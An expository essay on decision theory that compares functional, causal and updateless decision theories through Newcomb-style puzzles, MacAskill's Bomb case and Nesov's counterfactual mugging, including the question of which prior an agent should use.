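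Demski agrees that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" here. He would restrict the claim to single-player games that can be drawn as a tree of chance events and choices. Such a tree cannot represent a reward for following a theory as such, so no separate definition of fairness is needed, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value at the root. This makes the claim precise but also close to true by definition, since a critic like Schwarz denies that later choices should be judged from the root.

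### An evolutionary test

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) compares the theories in a computer simulation of 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. Each agent faced transparent Newcomb 100 times per generation. The large prize was 10,000, the small one 1,000, and the predictor was 99% accurate. After each generation, about 1% of the agents reproduced and about 1% died, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. A small fraction changed type at random.

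FDT took over the population within 100 generations. Even when every agent started with CDT, FDT took over within 200. This is unsurprising, because an FDT agent in this setting has an expected payoff of 9,910 per round, compared with 1,100 for a CDT agent.

Topper then drew the prizes at random between 1 and 1,000,000 and the accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs. The least accurate predictor in those three was right 68.9% of the time. FDT did not always win because, with accuracy p, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the small prize is less than (2 − 1/p) times the large one. Otherwise, an FDT agent takes both boxes and earns the same as a CDT agent. If the two prizes are drawn independently, one-boxing is better about 61% of the time, so three runs out of six is roughly what one would expect.

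Topper hoped to see the issue "settled empirically", but the simulation cannot settle it, because it rewards agents according to their policy and causal decision theorists already agree that one-boxing is the more profitable policy. A creature that left box A behind out of habit would have spread just as fast. The result does show that one-boxing remains advantageous even when predictors are quite inaccurate and prizes are modest, which matters to anyone asking what kinds of agents evolution would favour.

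### Bomb

So far the FDT agent who gives up $1,000 at least leaves with a million. MacAskill constructed a case in which she loses her life. She must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion (10^24) cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, is happy, and will never face another prediction.

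CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. To find what FDT recommends, let D be the loss in dollars from burning to death, and suppose the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

- Left: a bomb is there only if the predictor erred, so the expected loss is D ÷ 10^24.
- Right: the predictor almost certainly foresees this and plants the bomb, so the expected loss is almost exactly $100.

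Left is the better policy if D, the dollar value of avoiding burning to death, is less than about $10^26. If D is $1,000,000, the value given to death in the hitchhiker problem, the expected cost of Left is a minute fraction of a cent, so FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb in it. Someone who rated burning to death as worse than losing $10^26 would pay for Right even under FDT, but few people value their safety so highly, since anyone who crosses a road to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of a terrible death.

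One of MacAskill's readers suspects that the example exploits people's difficulty with tiny probabilities, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. With an error rate of 1%, Left costs $10 on average and Right costs $99, so FDT recommends accepting a visible $1,000 fine instead of paying $100. Even without the bomb, this advice still looks wrong to anyone who thinks the agent should choose between the outcomes in front of her.

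MacAskill turns that thought into a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each option yields should take the option that yields the most. He considers this one of the most basic requirements on a decision theory. In case nobody is ever entirely certain, he adds that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

Several readers replied that the principle also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. They are right, so the principle cannot serve as neutral ground, because those who think the traveller should pay have already rejected it. But they may still object to taking Left in Bomb. The hitchhiker in town and the agent facing two full boxes are in the situations their policies usually lead to, and both have benefited from being predictable. An agent who takes Left will see a bomb there only if the predictor has made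 a one-in-10^24 error, in which case her policy has already failed and following it will kill her.

Demski replies that a decision problem should include a definite account of how agents come to face it, and that a theory should be judged by how agents fare under that whole arrangement. In Bomb, those who take Left save $100 in all but one case in 10^24. Objecting to the remaining case is like complaining about a bet at excellent odds because it happened to lose. In game-theoretic terms, Left is part of the best strategy for the whole game, and Right is required only if a strategy must also be best from each later point onwards.

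The comparison with a bet is incomplete because a gambler who has lost can do nothing about it, whereas the agent in Bomb has not yet chosen and can still avoid the bomb for $100. Demski needs to show that she should still choose by the odds that held before she saw the bomb, which is the question of which prior to use. He also accepts an awkward consequence of his reply. If the problem stated only that Left contains a bomb and Right costs $100, it would be an entirely different problem under FDT and the agent would pay, so whether she should burn depends on what she knows about a predictor who is long dead.

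Another commenter points out that MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent sees. If the simulation saw no bomb, it had no reason to avoid Left and would have taken it. The real agent can then infer from the bomb that the predictor made a mistake. The predictor never examined her response to a bomb, so she loses nothing by taking Right. On this reading, updateless theories also recommend Right, so Bomb is no objection to FDT.

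If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. The commenter notes that a selfish agent could then conclude that she should take Right, even though a simulated choice of Left keeps the bomb out of the real box. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her. Updateless decision theory cannot give her this advice, because it ranks whole histories of the world without taking into account which person in them is her. In effect it requires her to care about her copies. The commenter concedes that this is a problem for a theory meant for humans, who plausibly are selfish in this way.

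The reply also assumes that the predictor ran a simulation that the agent might be. A predictor could instead work out her choice without simulating her, as one can work out what a program will print without running it. The agent could then be sure that she is the real one, unless every sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious, as one participant in the discussion suggests. FDT would still recommend Left, because the forecast would still depend on her decision procedure.

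## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a reward that can no longer come

The hitchhiker is already safe when he has to pay, and the agent in transparent Newcomb can see the million that her policy earned her. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has received nothing and never will. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the case. A predictor called Omega, whom the agent knows to be honest, tells him that she has tossed a fair coin and it landed tails. She had decided to ask him for $100 if it landed tails. If it had landed heads, she would have given him $10,000, but only if he would have paid the $100 on tails.

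Nesov rules out the obvious ways to avoid the problem. The agent had no warning before the toss, he will never meet Omega again, and his answer has no other effects. The coin is also deterministic. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, so the loser of a quantum coin toss might pay to benefit a version of himself who won. Nesov assumes that the coin lands tails in almost all branches and that the agent does not care about the rest.

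In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a precursor by Josh von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley. Each day a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar, to whom he can give a penny, or a god, who gives him a gold coin if and only if he would have given a penny to a beggar. *Timeline of decision theory* says it is unclear when von Korff thought of this. The traveller can expect to meet both beggars and gods because he plays every day, whereas Nesov's agent plays only once and has already lost.

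The sum before the toss is simple:

| Policy | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If she predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability p, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × p × $10,000, and refusing has an expected value of 0.5 × (1 − p) × $10,000. Paying is better when p is above 0.505.

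### What follows from FDT's formula

Yudkowsky and Soares work through nine dilemmas in their 2017 paper, but counterfactual mugging is not one of them, so FDT's verdict has to be derived from their formula. The agent sets the variable for his procedure's output when the coin has landed tails and Omega wants $100. That output determines both what he does on tails and what Omega predicts on heads. If the formula's P is the prior from before the toss, each side of the coin has a probability of 0.5. Paying is then worth $4,950 and refusing $0, so he pays. If P is already updated on Omega's announcement, heads has a probability of zero and paying is worth −$100, so he refuses.

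The formula does not condition on the observation, so the first reading is the intended one. The agent had never heard of Omega, but this doesn't change which policy is better. Even if he would have put the chance of such a meeting at one in a billion, that would shrink both policies' values by the same factor, and paying would still have the higher value.

Choosing a rule instead of an act is not enough to produce this result. An agent that evaluated the rule "pay on tails" while certain of tails would count only its $100 cost. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent must both choose a rule and stop conditioning on what it has observed in order to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act.

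Yudkowsky and Soares accept losses of this kind elsewhere. In one case, a blackmailer sends a letter only if she predicts that the victim will pay $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 she demands. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after receiving the letter, and loses the $1,000,000. But that agent is unlucky, because a policy of refusing usually prevents such letters from being sent. In counterfactual mugging, half of the agents who would pay lose $100, however good the predictor is.

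### Updateless decision theory

Counterfactual mugging contributed to the development of FDT, which can handle it. In July 2009, Yudkowsky listed it in *Timeless Decision Theory* among the problems he could not solve. He was working on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, and thought it dealt with Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker and the prisoner's dilemma. In his version of the mugging, Omega asks for $1,000 and the lost prize is $1,000,000. He was sure that the agent should pay, because anyone who expected many such encounters would change himself into someone who pays. But he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted the agent to decide as if it did not know how the coin had landed, and he could not say formally what that meant.

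*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) supplied a rule the following month. It treats the agent as a program and the possible worlds as larger programs that call it. When the agent receives an input, it calculates what would happen in all those worlds for each output it could return for that input, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. Its observations never lead it to set a world's probability to zero. It can leave a world out of the calculation only if the output makes no difference there. In counterfactual mugging, the heads world still counts because Omega's prediction depends on the output.

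This became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the optimal agent as the one whose policy is best by its prior beliefs. Such an agent can still learn from experience. In Dai's example, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. The policy that scores best under the prior gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn, exactly as someone who revised their beliefs would.

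Yudkowsky soon acknowledged that Dai might have solved his problem and that he might have to accept the rule, though he found some of its consequences for probability very hard to accept. FDT's later formula, like Dai's rule, does not condition on observations.

### Why the case is harder than the other two

CDT and EDT agents refuse Omega, although before the toss both would see the value of agreeing to pay. The same is true in Parfit's hitchhiker, but the two cases differ in who benefits. The counterfactual mugging entry on LessWrong, the online forum where Nesov published the case, distinguishes "all-upside" cases, where an updateless agent does better in his current situation, from "mixed-upside" ones, where the benefit goes to other possible versions of him. The hitchhiker's case is all-upside, and counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside.

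Suppose 100 payers and 100 refusers each meet an infallible Omega once, and the coin lands tails for half of each group. The payers average $4,950 and the refusers nothing. But among the 100 people Omega asks for money, every refuser ends up $100 richer than every payer. In transparent Newcomb, a defender of one-boxing could point out that nearly everyone who saw a full box was a one-boxer. Here an agent's policy doesn't affect whether Omega asks him for money, so being asked is no sign of a good policy.

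One of the better arguments for paying the driver doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging. If the driver never makes mistakes, he rescues only travellers who will pay, so a traveller who has reached the city cannot consistently treat his rescue as settled and his payment as open. An agent can refuse Omega without contradiction, because even an infallible Omega asks refusers for money whenever the coin lands tails.

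The agent also had no chance to bind himself, whereas the hitchhiker at least made a promise. Nesov notes that someone who knew of the game beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if he failed to hand over the $100, but Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the toss. The precommitment argument must therefore rely on a contract that the agent would have signed if he had known about the game.

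### Can an agent who updates still pay?

Under Global CDT, MacAskill's proposal to evaluate dispositions as well as acts, paying might be the wrong act but come from the right disposition. A proponent of commitment theory argues that this compromise fails when the coin is deterministic. Once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, heads is ruled out and was never possible, so a disposition to pay can no longer bring any benefit. An agent who foresaw the game could have acquired the disposition in time, but one who did not has no reason to acquire it now.

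The argument holds if we judge the disposition after the announcement. A defender of global CDT could instead judge it by the agent's beliefs before the toss, when the agent would have given heads a probability of one half whether or not the coin was deterministic. But then the defender, too, is using a prior that the agent has since revised, and must explain why we should use it to judge dispositions but not acts.

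Another argument for paying relies on simulation. If Omega predicts by simulating the agent, the agent cannot tell whether he is the real person on tails or the simulation on heads. If he gives the two even odds and cares what happens to the real person, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, the same as before, and he has ignored no evidence. As in Bomb, this argument works only if the predictor actually runs a simulation.

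The number of simulations can also lead an agent to the wrong choice. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, offers only $100 on heads, and runs two simulations. An agent who thinks he is simulated with a probability of two thirds will pay, because two thirds of $100 is more than one third of $101. But the policy of paying loses an average of 50 cents per game, because he has counted a single prize twice, once for each simulation. An updateless agent avoids this mistake because he adds up the results of whole histories, each of which contains the prize at most once.

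### Versions that favour paying

One of Nesov's readers offers a more everyday version. Two lottery tickets are left, one of which will win $10,000. A man is out when the seller calls, so his friend Bob spends $100 on a ticket for him, and it loses. Most people would probably say the man should repay Bob. But other readers point out that he has a friendship to maintain and may want Bob to do the same again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings from a friend who would not have repaid him.

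*Embedded Agency* (2019) presents a card game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who can predict her strategy but cannot see a hidden card, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob knows that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever her card is high, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she always hides her card, Bob answers 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time.

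If Alice holds a low card and hides it, she gives up 25 cents to protect a secret that would matter only if her card were high. Many people find this more natural than paying Omega, perhaps because Alice creates the situation herself and nobody seems to be tricking her. Habits from real card games may also contribute, since players who expect more hands have a causal reason to conceal weak ones. In a single game, an Alice who updates on seeing her low card will show it.

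Chris Leong and a forum user called Cousin_it independently devised a symmetric version, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands. She then pays $10,000 if she predicts that the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays no longer risks a loss, since he gains $9,900 either way, while someone who never pays gets nothing. The argument is that an agent is wrong to ignore the outcome that didn't happen if ignoring it leaves him worse off for certain.

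The comparison leaves out agents who respond differently to heads and tails. On tails, the prize depends on what the agent would have done on heads, so someone who pays only on heads leaves with $10,000, which is $100 more than someone who always pays. An agent who holds his heads response fixed loses $100 by paying on tails and gains nothing. If he instead thinks his two responses will match, he can update on tails and still pay, because paying is evidence that he would have paid on heads and so will get the prize in the actual world. An EDT agent could reason this way without caring what he would have won had the coin landed heads.

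One proposed repair is to charge $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that the two decisions are no longer identical. But a person who reasons alike in both situations will usually still give matching answers. If the responses really are independent, agents who update refuse whether the coin lands heads or tails and get nothing, while updateless agents get $9,900 or $9,800. Updating does lose money here, but the loss resembles the one in the prisoner's dilemma, where two people who each choose what is best for themselves can both end up worse off, a result causal decision theorists already accept. The loss from updating also does not carry over to Nesov's original case, in which the person who pays ends up $100 poorer.

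### A predictor who rewards refusers

Another reader of Nesov's post invented a rival to Omega called No-mega. She asks for nothing, and gives the agent $10,000 if she predicts that he would have refused to give Omega $100 if asked. Suppose he will meet No-mega with probability r and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is then worth (1 − r) × $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth r × $10,000. Paying is better only if r is below 4,950 ÷ 14,950, or about 0.33.

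The natural reply, that the agent has met Omega and No-mega remains wildly unlikely, uses an observation to revise r. A critic will ask why he may take into account that Omega appeared but not that her coin landed tails. If he may use neither fact, he must decide from what he knew before Omega appeared, when he had no more reason to expect one predictor than the other. With r at 0.5, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000, so a strictly updateless agent would refuse to pay Omega even after meeting her.

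Defenders can add a third predictor, who rewards agents who pay just as No-mega rewards those who refuse. If the agent once thought these two predictors equally likely, their rewards cancel out, and only Omega's offer affects the decision. This prior seems sensible, but it makes the agent's choice depend on the probabilities he would have given to many imaginary predictors.

They might instead exclude No-mega as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside problems that punish an agent for behaving rationally in a different problem, and No-mega responds to what the agent would do in Omega's game. But when the coin lands heads, Omega also responds to what the agent would do in a situation that has not arisen. The heads and tails branches of Omega's game count as one problem only because a single coin toss connects them, and a random choice between Omega and No-mega would connect their games in the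 same way.

### Which prior counts

With a fair coin, it doesn't matter how far back the agent goes for his prior, because he would have said 50% at any time before the toss. It can matter in a variant that replaces the coin with a ball already in an urn. Omega asks for $1,000 if the ball is blue, and gives $1,000 if it is red and the agent would have paid on blue. Since the stakes are equal, paying is the better policy exactly when the prior probability of red is above 50%. Suppose the agent thought red was 60% likely on Monday, then saw new evidence and thought it was 40% likely on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Omega shows him a blue ball. Paying is the better policy under Monday's beliefs but not under Tuesday's, so telling him to use his prior doesn't settle whether he should pay.

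Going back as far as possible would give a definite answer, but not an attractive one. A machine built the day before the toss would pay, while an otherwise identical machine would refuse if it were built the day after by someone who knew the result and gave it a prior that gave heads no probability. A person's earliest beliefs were also mostly ignorant and included no probability for Omega. *Embedded Agency* describes UDT as an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but one that makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Demski suggests using the prior for the problem at hand, which works for written puzzles because the description specifies a starting point, but in other cases someone has to decide where the problem begins.

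The problem gets harder when Omega replaces the coin with a fact of arithmetic. In the logical version described on LessWrong, she uses the 10,000th digit of pi, which the agent does not know, and counts odd as heads and even as tails. Suppose she tells him that the digit is even and asks for $100. Before she told him, he would have thought odd and even equally likely, so by that prior he should pay. But the digit could never have been odd, so the $4,950 average gives half its weight to a mathematically impossible case. A better mathematician, who had always known the digit, would refuse.

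Whether the agent should pay depends on how ignorant he used to be, and it is unclear why he should still act on that earlier ignorance. The reason for paying looks weak if he could have computed the digit in a second but didn't bother. He must also trust that Omega chose the question without regard to the answer, because otherwise she could look up even digits and collect $100 for each. Some people have proposed using logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical claims before they can prove them. Such an algorithm could supply the 50% probability, but someone would still have to specify which stage of its calculations the agent should use.

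### The case for refusing

An agent who refuses can defend himself by saying that the coin landed tails, so paying will cost him $100 and make nobody better off. He can agree that if he had known of the game while he still thought heads 50% likely, he would have bound himself to pay, and that this would have been right. His judgement has changed because his evidence has, just as it can be sensible to buy a lottery ticket at good odds and throw it away once it has lost.

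His defence also settles which prior to use, since he uses everything he knows. A defender of UDT may reply that he is inconsistent, because beforehand he would have wanted to pay. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a response by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne to a similar complaint. They hold that a disaster does not count against a decision rule if its followers would have avoided it had they been able to bind themselves. Nesov's agent, too, had no way to bind himself. Meacham argues that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected, a conclusion that fits his own cohesive decision theory. But someone who refuses to pay Omega needs only the narrower claim that missing a chance to bind himself gives him no reason to act as though he had taken it.

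Like UDT, the form of CDT that Barnett defends in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* selects policies and does not condition on some observations. Barnett argues that a decision procedure must work this way to take account of predictors and simulations, and that doing so is an advantage when an agent needs to give reliable assurances. The point about assurances is strong in Parfit's hitchhiker, where the driver will act on what the traveller tells her. But in counterfactual mugging, Nesov's agent gave no assurance, and nobody asked him for one before the toss.

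Refusing also costs less than it may seem to. Once the agent knows that such games exist, CDT itself recommends, as it did for the hitchhiker in the desert, that he become someone who pays in any game where the predictor has not yet examined him. He then refuses only in games where she made her prediction before he changed. In those games he forgoes $10,000 if the coin lands heads and keeps his $100 if it lands tails.
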